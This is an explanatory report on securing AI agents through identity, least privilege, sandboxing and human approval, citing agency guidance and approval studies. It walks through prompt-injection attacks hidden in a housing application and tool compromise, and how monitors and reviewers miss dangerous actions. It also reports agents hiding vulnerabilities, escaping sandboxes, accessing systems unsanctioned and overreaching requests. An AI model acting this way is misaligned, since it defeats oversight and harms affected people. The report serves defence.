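Privilege risks come from an agent's access rights. In the agencies' example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log records the attacker's actions as the trusted agent's, which delays detection.

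Design and configuration risks come from how the organisation set the system up. For example, a customer support agent might check its permissions only at start-up and reuse the result. If an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, the agent still has access to account functions that should require a fresh check each time. Because the agent isn't isolated from neighbouring agents, the attacker can then reach billing and refunds.

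Behaviour risks include specification gaming and deception, for example when an agent hides a vulnerability it has found. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and data. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a wrong payment and nobody can tell from the fragmented logs which one caused it.

The categories overlap a good deal. In three of the agencies' five scenarios, the organisation had given the agent broad access that its task did not need, which explains why so many of the recommended controls concern access. The agencies arrange them by stage:

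| Stage | Technical limits the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Design | A cryptographic identity for each agent; a registry of agents; fixed limits on planning; separate agents for separate functions |
| Development | An approved list of tools and versions; checks on outside components; no agent may change its own privileges; a way to roll back to an earlier version |
| Deployment | Access that grows in phases; rules in the tools' interfaces that block forbidden actions; isolation; no write access to logs |
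| Operation | Short-lived credentials for privileged actions; a permission check for every request; limits on resource use; regular tests of whether the agent can get past its safeguards |

The agencies wrote the design advice mainly for developers, and the advice on deployment and operation for vendors and operators. A city that buys an AI agent for housing can set its own network rules, but it can't easily give the agent a cryptographic identity if the supplier built it to log in with a shared password. The city therefore has to ask how the agent logs in before signing the contract.

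### Starting with low-risk tasks

The agencies make all of this conditional on organisations using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest first considering whether a repetitive process could be reduced or dropped, since that may carry less risk than automating it with an agent. The web edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, keeps the restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

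Read literally, it rules out the housing agent, because payslips are sensitive. But the same agencies recommend controls for "high stakes actions", which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. ASD's later advice leaves this conflict unresolved. In late July, ASD (2026) encouraged organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. In August, ASD (2026) gave individuals the stricter version, with no mention of expanding later.

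The condition makes most sense as the start of a sequence. The May guidance describes "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation widens an agent's access as it learns how the agent behaves, and narrows it after failures. The housing office could begin with an agent that only lists missing documents for a clerk, then let it write to applicants if that went well for some months. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advised organisations to start small, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes the NCSC's test for when to stop, which is that an agent is not ready if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

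### A separate identity and a key that expires

The easiest way to connect an agent to a records system is to let it log in with a clerk's account. The system then logs everything the agent does under the clerk's name, and the office can't revoke the agent's access without also locking out the clerk.

A new control in Australia's main manual of security controls recommends giving every AI agent a unique identity, distinct from staff accounts and from other agents (ASD, *Information security manual September 2026 changes*, 2026). Two other new controls recommend keeping a register of agents and verifying it regularly. For each agent, the register lists an owner, a business purpose, its accounts and credentials, and the tools, permissions and data it can reach. ASD also changed "users" to "human users" in 37 existing controls, which distinguishes people from agents that hold accounts.

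The six agencies want the identity to be cryptographic, so that an agent proves who it is with a secret key instead of just giving a name. Put together, their recommendations work roughly like this for a refund:

1. The housing agent asks for permission to make one refund and signs the request with its key.
2. A central access service looks the agent up in the registry and refuses any agent or key that is not there.
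3. The service checks whether the agent's role and current task allow the refund.
4. If they do, it issues a token, a digital pass that covers this one action and soon expires.
5. The payment system checks the token before it pays.
6. When the task ends, the service withdraws any extra rights.

The third step happens again for every request. That would have stopped the attack on the customer support agent, because the attack depended on an old permission.

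Short-lived credentials mainly protect against theft. A thief can use a stolen password that works for a year about 50,000 times as long as a token that expires after ten minutes. ASD's manual lists short-lived credentials as the preferred option for all applications. It also recommends that no two applications share a credential and that test systems never share credentials with live systems. Otherwise, a credential from the housing agent's trial, perhaps left in a supplier's test files, could give access to real residents' records.

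None of this helps much against prompt injection. The agent does the work on the attacker's behalf, using a valid identity and a fresh token, so the attacker doesn't need to steal the key. The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected code. A housing agent that has just read a malicious PDF would still pass, because the PDF changes the text in its memory, not its code.

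### Proving on whose behalf an agent acts

When a clerk asks an agent to issue a refund, the agent's identity shows which agent made the request, but the payment system may also need a record of who asked for it. If the agent logs in as the clerk, the record wrongly shows that the clerk made the request. If the agent uses only its own account, the record omits the clerk, and a junior clerk could get the agent to do things that the clerk is not allowed to do. With delegation, the access token names both the clerk and the agent. OAuth, a widely used protocol for giving one application limited access to another, has had an extension for such tokens since 2020.

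Delegation becomes harder when it passes through several agents. A clerk might ask a case agent to finish an application, the case agent might pass the fee to a refund agent, and the refund agent might call an outside payment service. That service needs evidence that the authority came from the clerk and that no agent expanded it. The six agencies recommend that every delegation have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom, and that no agent delegate without approval.

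US work on this is at an earlier stage. NIST's agent standards programme includes research on how agents prove their identity to people and to each other, and NIST took comments until April on a concept paper about identity and authorisation. A public standard would help partly because a registry covers only an organisation's own agents. If an applicant uses a personal AI assistant to fill in the form, the housing office will not have registered that assistant and will need some other proof that it acts for her.

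Under ASD's manual, when a person uses an agent, the tools the agent calls should apply both the person's access rights and a separate authorisation for the agent's current task, and allow only what both permit. If a clerk who may open every file in the northern district asks an agent to process one application there, the agent can open only the file for that application. The rule also stops an insider from using an update agent to delete firewall logs that the insider has no right to delete.

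The rule works less well when no person is involved. If the housing agent processes a queue overnight, no clerk's rights limit it, so its limits depend on how narrowly the office defined the task. Treating the applicant as the user would be stricter, but applicants have no rights in the records system, so the agent could do nothing for them.

Even a perfect chain of delegation proves only that an agent was authorized to act. For example, it can show that a clerk allowed an agent to process refunds, but not that the clerk wanted a particular refund.

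### Least privilege and lists of what is allowed

Least privilege can be hard to apply because someone has to work out what each task requires. The six agencies mention a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings but needs only its user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The developers probably chose these broad permissions because each was a single setting. The agencies recommend limiting each permission to specific resources, operations and time periods.

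The refund tool, for example, could be restricted to varying degrees. The broadest version lets the agent pay any amount to any account. A narrower one sets a maximum amount. The narrowest has no field for an account number. The agent supplies only the number of an earlier payment, and the payment system sends the money back to where it came from. The agent can still do its job, but a hidden instruction to pay a stranger cannot take effect. Controls like this are inexpensive, and most offices could specify them without knowing anything about language models.

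An allowlist applies the same idea to tools. The organisation names the tools and versions that the agent may use, and the harness blocks the rest. A deny list blocks only what it names, so it misses anything its author didn't think of. The agencies recommend both, but they warn that an incomplete or outdated allowlist can also leave an agent with access it shouldn't have.

Network allowlists specify the addresses that an agent's software may contact. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the NCSC recommends blocking all connections by default where possible and opening only the required ones. It mentions a more precise alternative, a "service-aware" proxy. A plain allowlist checks only where a request is going, so an agent allowed to download from a file-sharing site may also be able to upload to it. A service-aware proxy can allow the download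 and block the upload.

### Isolation

A sandbox is a closed environment where software can run without reaching the systems around it. The NCSC published interim advice on sandboxes in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models carried out unsanctioned activity, and formal guidance will replace it. For higher-risk agents, the agency recommends a robust sandbox that contains only what the task needs. It also recommends separating, where possible, the environment where the agent acts, the supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model from one another.

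The British advice goes beyond the joint guidance of May on two points. The NCSC counts every credential within an agent's reach, including logged-in sessions, as part of its "blast radius", the area that a failure can damage. A sandbox is therefore much less useful if a clerk's logged-in browser is open inside it. The NCSC also warns that an agent may find flaws in the sandbox and escape. It advises organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, and to be able to cut an agent off at once from the network and from the model that drives it.

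The advice followed a report by the UK AI Security Institute on an incident in its own testing. The accountancy body ICAEW notes that the testers had not restricted their agents' access to the open internet, whereas a properly configured business system should restrict it. ICAEW also concludes from the report that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. This is plausible if an agent can find holes in the barriers. But agents can act faster than the people monitoring them can follow, so a barrier that fails occasionally may still catch more than a person would.

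Isolation also protects outsiders. In October, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued a critical alert after AI agents had accessed the live systems of Indian organisations. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) reports that none of the organisations knew of the access until the model's provider disclosed it after an internal review. An agent register would not have helped them, since the agents were not theirs. They depended on their own ordinary security and on the provider's containment, and both had failed.

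### Messages between agents

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. If agent A fully trusts agent B, anyone who compromises B also has some control over A. The six agencies recommend that agents authenticate each other on every call and check each message for integrity (nobody has altered it) and freshness (nobody has re-sent an old one).

These checks establish who sent a message, but a compromised agent can send a false message with a valid signature. The agencies therefore also recommend dividing the work among roles such as "Reader", "Actuator" and "Orchestrator", with clear boundaries between them. In the housing office, a reader would open the applicants' documents and fill in a fixed form with a name, an income and a date, but would have no other tools. An actuator would send letters and refunds but would never see the documents. An instruction in a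 payslip could then reach only the reader, which could not act on it or pass it on through a number field. The attacker could still get the reader to enter a false income. A free-text field for "other remarks" would weaken the arrangement, because the actuator would again be reading the attacker's words.

For riskier actions, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. Agreement adds more protection when the agents differ more from each other. If a hidden instruction fools each of two agents 5% of the time, it fools both 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, but the figure could be close to 5% if they are copies of the same model reading the same text. A simple script that checks the action, for example by comparing a refund with the payment record, is often more useful than a second opinion from the same model.

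### Tools from outside suppliers

An agent chooses its tools partly by reading their descriptions, a weakness that ordinary software doesn't have. The six agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A supplier or an attacker can therefore make an agent more likely to choose a tool by rewording its description. The agencies recommend a standard format for descriptions that leaves out persuasive language.

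Attackers also publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones, a practice the agencies call squatting. Other tools load new packages while they run, so the agent may run code that the office did not approve. A tool's output can also carry hidden instructions, as an applicant's PDF can.

The agencies recommend taking components only from trusted sources, keeping a registry of them, and allowing only approved versions. They also refer buyers to CISA's guidance on the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. ASD's manual adds that only administrators should be able to give outside applications access through OAuth. Without this control, an employee could connect an unapproved AI assistant to the office mailbox by clicking "allow". Under the manual, organisations should also review all such grants at least every six months.

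Locking the version blocks malicious updates, but it also delays security fixes until someone approves them, which may take a while in a city with a small IT department.

### Why Australia concentrates on the harness

In September, ASD published guidance on how the harness, the software around a model, affects security, governance and operational risk, according to its announcement. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges controls in the harness. If developers can't train the weakness out of the model, the harness has to limit what a successful attack can do.

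In a July update on cyber defence, ASD (2026) had already argued that harnesses also matter for capability. It wrote that a well-engineered harness can matter as much as the model inside it, and that a good harness with mid-tier models can achieve results comparable to those of top models. The agency meant this mainly to encourage defenders without access to the best models, but it also implies that an organisation should reassess an agent when the harness changes, even if the model stays the same.

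Under the new controls in ASD's manual, a harness should mark external content clearly as separate from system instructions, validate and clean it, and prevent it from changing security policies, tool permissions or approval requirements. It should also keep treating the content as untrusted after processing. If the housing agent summarises a malicious PDF, the summary may contain the malicious instruction in the agent's own words, and a harness that treated the agent's notes as trusted would let the instruction through a week later.

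The manual doesn't explain how to reliably separate instructions from content inside the model, and if ASD is right about prompt injection, nobody can do this. However, an organisation can enforce the part of the control that lists what the text must not change, by keeping permissions and policies in ordinary software that the model can't edit.

### A hidden instruction in a housing application

Suppose the office has put the controls above in place, and the agent follows all the instructions hidden in an applicant's PDF.

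| Hidden instruction | Control that stops it | What the attacker can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund to a stranger's account | The refund tool returns money only to the original payer | A refund of the applicant's own fee that the office does not owe |
| Open another resident's file | The token covers one case | Access to anything else in that case, such as a partner's payslip |
| Email a document to an outside address | The mail tool writes only to the contact on file; the network allowlist blocks other routes | Internal notes sent to the applicant, who is the contact on file |
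| Download and run a program | The tool allowlist and the sandbox | Damage beyond the sandbox, if it has an unknown flaw |
| Delete the log entries | The agent has no write access to logs | Extra activity that makes the log harder to read |
| Remember to favour this applicant | Memory is separate for each case, and its contents stay untrusted | Influence on later steps in the same case |
| Mark the application complete | None of the permission controls | A false entry in the file |

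The last row matters most. The agent's job is to mark applications complete, so it can't do that job if the office removes the permission. Permissions can limit the kinds of action an agent takes, but they can't determine whether the evidence in a given case justifies an action. An attacker who stays within the agent's normal work will pass every check on identity, tools and network.

Other controls can narrow this gap. The six agencies recommend confirming critical parts of an agent's output against several sources, so a script could prevent a file from being marked complete unless it contains all the required documents. The script would catch an empty file but not a forged payslip, which can also fool clerks. A dishonest applicant could then do roughly as much harm as with a human official, except that the same trick might work on every application until somebody notices.

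The middle column applies only if the office has set up each control correctly. If the token covered the whole district instead of one case, the second row would describe a data breach affecting thousands of residents.

### Measured effects on attacks and on usefulness

Researchers have measured some of these controls in simulated workplaces, where an agent completes ordinary tasks with email, bank and travel tools while some of the material it reads contains an attack. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of this kind, evaluated a simple form of least privilege among other defences. The model chose the tools it needed for the task before it read any outside material, and the harness removed the rest. Successful attacks fell from over half of the attempts to under 8%. However, in 17% of the test cases, the tools that the task required were enough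 to carry out the attack. These cases resemble the last row of the housing table.

*Progent* (Shi, He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses more detailed permissions. Its rules cover a tool's inputs as well as the tool itself, so an agent might be allowed to send money only to certain recipients. Ordinary software enforces the rules. In the first version of the paper, the share of successful attacks in AgentDojo fell from 41.2% to 2.2%, with little loss of usefulness.

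A more thorough redesign lowers performance more. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between one model that sees only the user's request and writes the plan, and another that reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Software between them tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against the security rules before every tool call. The system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with a guarantee that the rules held, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. The guarantee covers what the agent does with the material, not whether the material is true.

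A drop of seven percentage points in task completion seems acceptable for an agent that handles money, though the tasks that fail may be the ones an office most wants to automate. An agent that must plan before it reads will do poorly when the next step depends on what a letter says, as it often does in the housing office.

These rates call for some caution because the six agencies warn that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds 2.2% of the time, someone who submits 50 applications has about a two-in-three chance of at least one success (1 − 0.978^50). With a refund tool that accepts any account, one success could send a large payment to a stranger, while the narrow version would only return one application fee to the person who paid it.

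## Human approval and its limits

Permissions can stop the housing agent from paying a stranger, but they can't determine whether the office owes a particular applicant a refund. The frameworks leave that judgement to people and call this human control or human oversight. These terms cover anything from a clerk who confirms every step to a supervisor who reads a few finished cases.

### Four kinds of oversight

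| Kind of oversight | In the housing office | What the office gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | A clerk confirms each file the agent opens and each letter it sends | Most of the time the agent was meant to save |
| Approval of consequential or irreversible actions | A clerk confirms refunds and refusals | A check on the small earlier steps that led to the refund |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | A clerk watches the agent work and can stop it | Protection from actions that finish before the clerk reacts |
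| Review afterwards | A supervisor reads a selection of last week's cases | The chance to prevent the harm |

With either form of approval, the agent waits if the clerk is away, but under supervision or later review it continues, so the action goes through if the clerk isn't paying attention.

In practice people mix the four. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use coding agents. Some set limits in advance, some followed the agent as it worked and some checked the result at the end. How closely they looked depended on how important the task was, how much they trusted the agent and how much time they had.

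### Singapore's checkpoints

IMDA concedes in its framework that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes "impractical at scale". It recommends human checkpoints instead, points at which the agent must stop until a person approves the next action. IMDA suggests placing them before four kinds of action:

- high-stakes ones, such as edits to sensitive data or final decisions in health care and law;
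- irreversible ones, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages;
- unusual ones, such as opening a database outside the agent's job;
- any that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The housing agent would therefore stop for approval before refunds, refusals and letters. Stopping for every letter would be difficult, because the agent writes one for many of its applications. The office could approve a standard request for a missing payslip once, as a template, and keep the checkpoint for letters that the agent words itself. Unusual actions are difficult for a different reason, because software has to recognise them before a clerk can be asked. IMDA wants the system to refuse the action by default if no supervisor is reachable.

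Under the framework, the approval request should also be short, give the context and make the risk clear, rather than consist of long logs. A yes or no is enough for simple access. For a plan, letting the person edit it may be more useful. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written reason before the person approves or rejects it.

One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. It reads files without asking for permission. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, and it asks again if a new command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. The recruitment company X0PA, another case study, keeps people involved at the shortlist and the final selection.

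### Article 14 and automation bias

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control.

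Article 14 names only one action that needs human approval, which is acting on a match from remote biometric identification. Two competent people must first confirm the match separately, except in some policing and border control uses. If the housing agent counted as high-risk, the city might comply by supervising it and being able to reverse its decisions, whereas IMDA would have a clerk approve each refund. China's Opinions reserve some decisions for the user but do not ensure that the user pays attention when making them.

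Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. A housing clerk could do both in one case by missing a forged payslip because the agent raised no concern and then approving the refund it wrongly proposed.

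It is doubtful that knowing the risks makes people review agents' actions more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness of problems and their approval habits. Because this is a survey of habits, it can't show that awareness makes people careless, but it suggests that a warning in the manual will achieve little.

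Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act concentrates on providers, although a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. A supplier can describe automation bias in its documentation, but the city using the system decides how many requests each clerk must handle a day.

### Four hundred actions a day

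If the housing agent takes 400 actions a day and a clerk needs one minute to check each one, checking them all takes 6 hours 40 minutes, which is nearly a full working day with no breaks or other duties. Unless the office dedicates a clerk to this work, it has to sample, batch or delegate the checks.

Sampling means checking only some of the actions. Checking a random 40 of the day's 400 actions takes the clerk 40 minutes. But if four of the 400 are wrong each day, the clerk will on average see two of the 20 errors in a five-day week. Sampling works well for estimating how often the agent fails, but it is unlikely to stop a particular failure. The office can find more errors by checking more refunds and fewer file openings, if it knows in advance where errors are likely.

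Batching means checking many actions together. The clerk might get 20 actions on one screen and review them in four minutes. This cuts the day's total to 80 minutes but leaves only 12 seconds for each action. Applicants also have to wait until the list is full. But the clerk can see patterns in a list that don't show up in single requests, such as three refunds to one address.

Delegating means giving the check to someone or something else. A script could approve any refund under €50 that matches a payment record. Fatigue would not affect it, but it would miss problems its author had not foreseen, and an attacker who learned the limit could keep requests below it. The office could also use a second AI model, which would make its own errors.

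### How often people approve

Most of the data on approval comes from coding agents, because they have asked users for permission millions of times. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

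A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Other figures in the August article are more informative. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they were willing to refuse when a question seemed worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that approved some commands in advance.

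In February, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, which gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) summarises. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to supervising the agent, which may be a sensible trade. But Claude Code asked about each action by default, so part of the change may come from people who always wanted fewer questions and eventually found the setting, according to the study's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

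In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved some type of action without close review. Those who worked on safety-critical systems did so more than others for six of the seven types of action.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

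### What people catch

Usage data can't show how many approved actions were dangerous, so researchers have to test with actions they know are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

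Anthropic was making the case for a new product feature, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Both are reasons to expect a lower figure than careful owners of a real system would achieve. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

Other experiments found better results under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions. Most let the assistant call the airport unasked, and about a third let it read private messages.

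Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people review a coding agent's finished work. They gave 36 people six programming tasks to do with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they felt sure would not have exposed most of the missed defects.

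In a fourth experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Problems each person faced | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command in a session | 13.6% |
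| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python or better | Two hidden defects in six tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Six unsafe requests in 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 non-experts | Seven excessive actions in 18 | 59.6% |

The experiments differ in their tasks and participants, so the table is not a ranking. Still, people caught the smallest share of problems where problems were rarest, and problems are usually rarer in real work than in any of these tests. A housing clerk might see 200 valid refunds before a bad one. Catch rates of 40–60% are therefore probably too high to expect from people doing routine approvals under time pressure.

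### Who takes the blame

Approval rules meant to keep people in control can end up mainly identifying someone to blame, which protects the organisation better than the public. Suppose a clerk has a minute for each of 400 requests and approves a refund based on a forged document. The log records the clerk's name and approval. The supplier can point to the checkpoint it built and the city can point to the clerk, though neither gave the clerk enough time or evidence to find the forgery.

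*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from three small studies of an agent that uses a web browser. It argues that the usual approach, describing and summarising an agent's steps, does not support effective checking and creates an "illusion of accountability". Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about a system once someone is overseeing it.

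One proposed remedy moves the burden from the individual to the institution. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up the scholar Ben Green's suggestion that an institution should have to justify and evaluate an AI system, subject to democratic review, before using it. The housing office would then have to show in advance that clerks can catch the agent's errors at the planned speed. IMDA goes part of the way by holding the organisation accountable along with the people who oversee the agent, and by asking organisations to audit whether their approvals work.

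### Fewer and clearer requests

Defenders of human approval can answer that most of the bad results come from bad arrangements, and that an office should ask less often if attention falls with every prompt. Anthropic's figures partly support this, because the testers did about three times better early in a session than late, although even their early rate was only 17%. Yan also tested having a model allow eight of the 18 actions and send the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to a person. In this short session, where fatigue had little time to build up, people blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than when they had to review all 18.

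Letting users set rules in advance worked less well. In the third version of the experiment, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of excessive actions. Frameworks that rely on users to set their own boundaries may be similarly weak. One of IMDA's four checkpoints relies on users in this way, and China's Opinions seem to allow it.

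Where checkpoints are placed may matter more than how many there are. Users who readily approved single commands rejected 39% of plans, perhaps because a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve. Some of those rejections surely reflected taste rather than danger. A housing office could apply this by asking a clerk to approve the agent's plan for a whole case, with the letter, refund and status change on one page.

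A better approval request can also include facts that an ordinary one leaves out. Hossain and colleagues studied cases in which every part of a request looks acceptable but earlier events make it forbidden. In their example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, but the prompt doesn't show that the file contains the raw rows.

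The study compared the ordinary prompt with three others. One added the exact details of the action, and another added the user's original instruction and a full log. The third rearranged the log's facts into a statement of what the action would do, linked to the evidence. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% with the ordinary prompt to 43.3% with the exact details, 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the statement. The drop from the ordinary prompt to the log is large, but the further drop with the statement could be due to chance. People also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests, and the median decision time rose from 16.3 seconds to 33.2 with the statement. At that pace, 400 requests would take about 3 hours 40 minutes, so clearer requests help most when people also have fewer to review.

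Presenting an agent's work more clearly can make reviewers more confident in its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. If only refusals need a written reason, approving becomes the easier choice. An office that wants written reasons for high-risk decisions should therefore require them for approvals as well as refusals, as IMDA's wording does.

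### Training the people who approve

IMDA recommends teaching users how agents commonly fail, for example by inventing facts or getting stuck in a loop after an error. It also recommends refresher courses, a way to report wrong actions, and overseers who know the subject well enough to judge the agent's work. X0PA teaches recruiters that its agents may misread an unusual career path. A similar lesson for housing clerks might cover applicants with irregular income.

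The study by Dissanayake and colleagues supports the emphasis on expertise. Beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Knowing the work seems to matter more than knowing the tool, which strengthens IMDA's concern that agents will take over the entry-level tasks on which new staff learn. If no junior clerk assesses applications by hand, the office will eventually have nobody who can check the agent. IMDA advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give people enough practice to keep them.

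Feedback may help too. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4% in the next three. Practice could account for some of this, as the experiment had no group without feedback. The effect of seeing a failure faded quickly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

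### Automated review and its errors

Anthropic responded by replacing most approval requests with automated checks. Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans have used a second model by default to check risky actions and block those that seem destructive or beyond what the user asked for. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, this model stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review to the automated check would have stopped very few more.

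The reviewer's record on real cases is weaker. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran it on 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone too far, and it missed 17%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At 400 actions a day, that would mean one or two false alarms, which a clerk could easily handle. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

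The method would only partly work in a housing office. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the documents the agent has read, because those could contain hidden instructions. It therefore can't judge whether a payslip justifies marking an application complete. It also relies on what the user asked for, and nobody asks for a particular refund when an agent works through a queue overnight. Automated review could catch an attempt to delete records or send files outside the office, but judging the merits of a case would still require a script with access to the payment records or a clerk with enough time to read the file.

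IMDA suggests that an organisation track how often its clerks override the agent and how quickly they respond, to find out whether they are really reading the requests. Response time looks useful, since participants in the programming study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A low override rate could mean either careless clerks or a good agent. The office could find out which by borrowing the experiments' method and adding a false refund request to the queue once a week, with the payment disabled. After a year it would have about 50 results, enough to distinguish a team that catches most bad requests from one that catches very few.

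## Testing an agent before deployment

Adding false refund requests to the queue tests the clerks. The housing office also needs to know how often the agent proposes a wrong refund, preferably before real applicants depend on it.

Testers mostly test a chatbot by grading its answers to questions, but that isn't enough for an agent, because its final message can be correct even if its actions were wrong. Suppose a tester invents an applicant who paid the fee twice, and the agent reports that it has refunded one payment. The tester first looks for the refund in the payment system, since the agent's report may be false, and then checks the steps the agent took. If it opened three other residents' files before finding the right one, the refund is correct but the office has a privacy problem. The tester also checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order with the right inputs,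 and whether it waited for a clerk's approval if office policy required it.

Testers repeat each task and report a rate because a model can respond differently to the same input. For example, an agent may wait for approval in one run and act without it in the next.

Published scores usually describe a model inside a harness the tester chose. The city will run the model in its supplier's harness, connected to the city's own records and payment system. If a harness can matter as much as the model, as ASD argues, the city can't rely on the published score and has to test the agent it is buying.

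### What Singapore recommends

IMDA suggests testing an agent's accuracy, compliance with policy, proper use of tools, and handling of errors and unusual cases. It recommends testing the whole workflow, including the agent's reasoning, repeatedly and with varied data. Some runs should repeat the same case with small changes to see whether the result is stable. For example, someone testing a housing agent could submit the same application twice, with the income written first as "2,400" and then as "2400.00".

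IMDA advises using different graders for different parts of an agent's work. A script can compare a refund with the payment record, but a person or another model has to judge whether a letter explains a refusal properly. Someone also has to review the whole run, because a pattern across several steps may not show in any single step.

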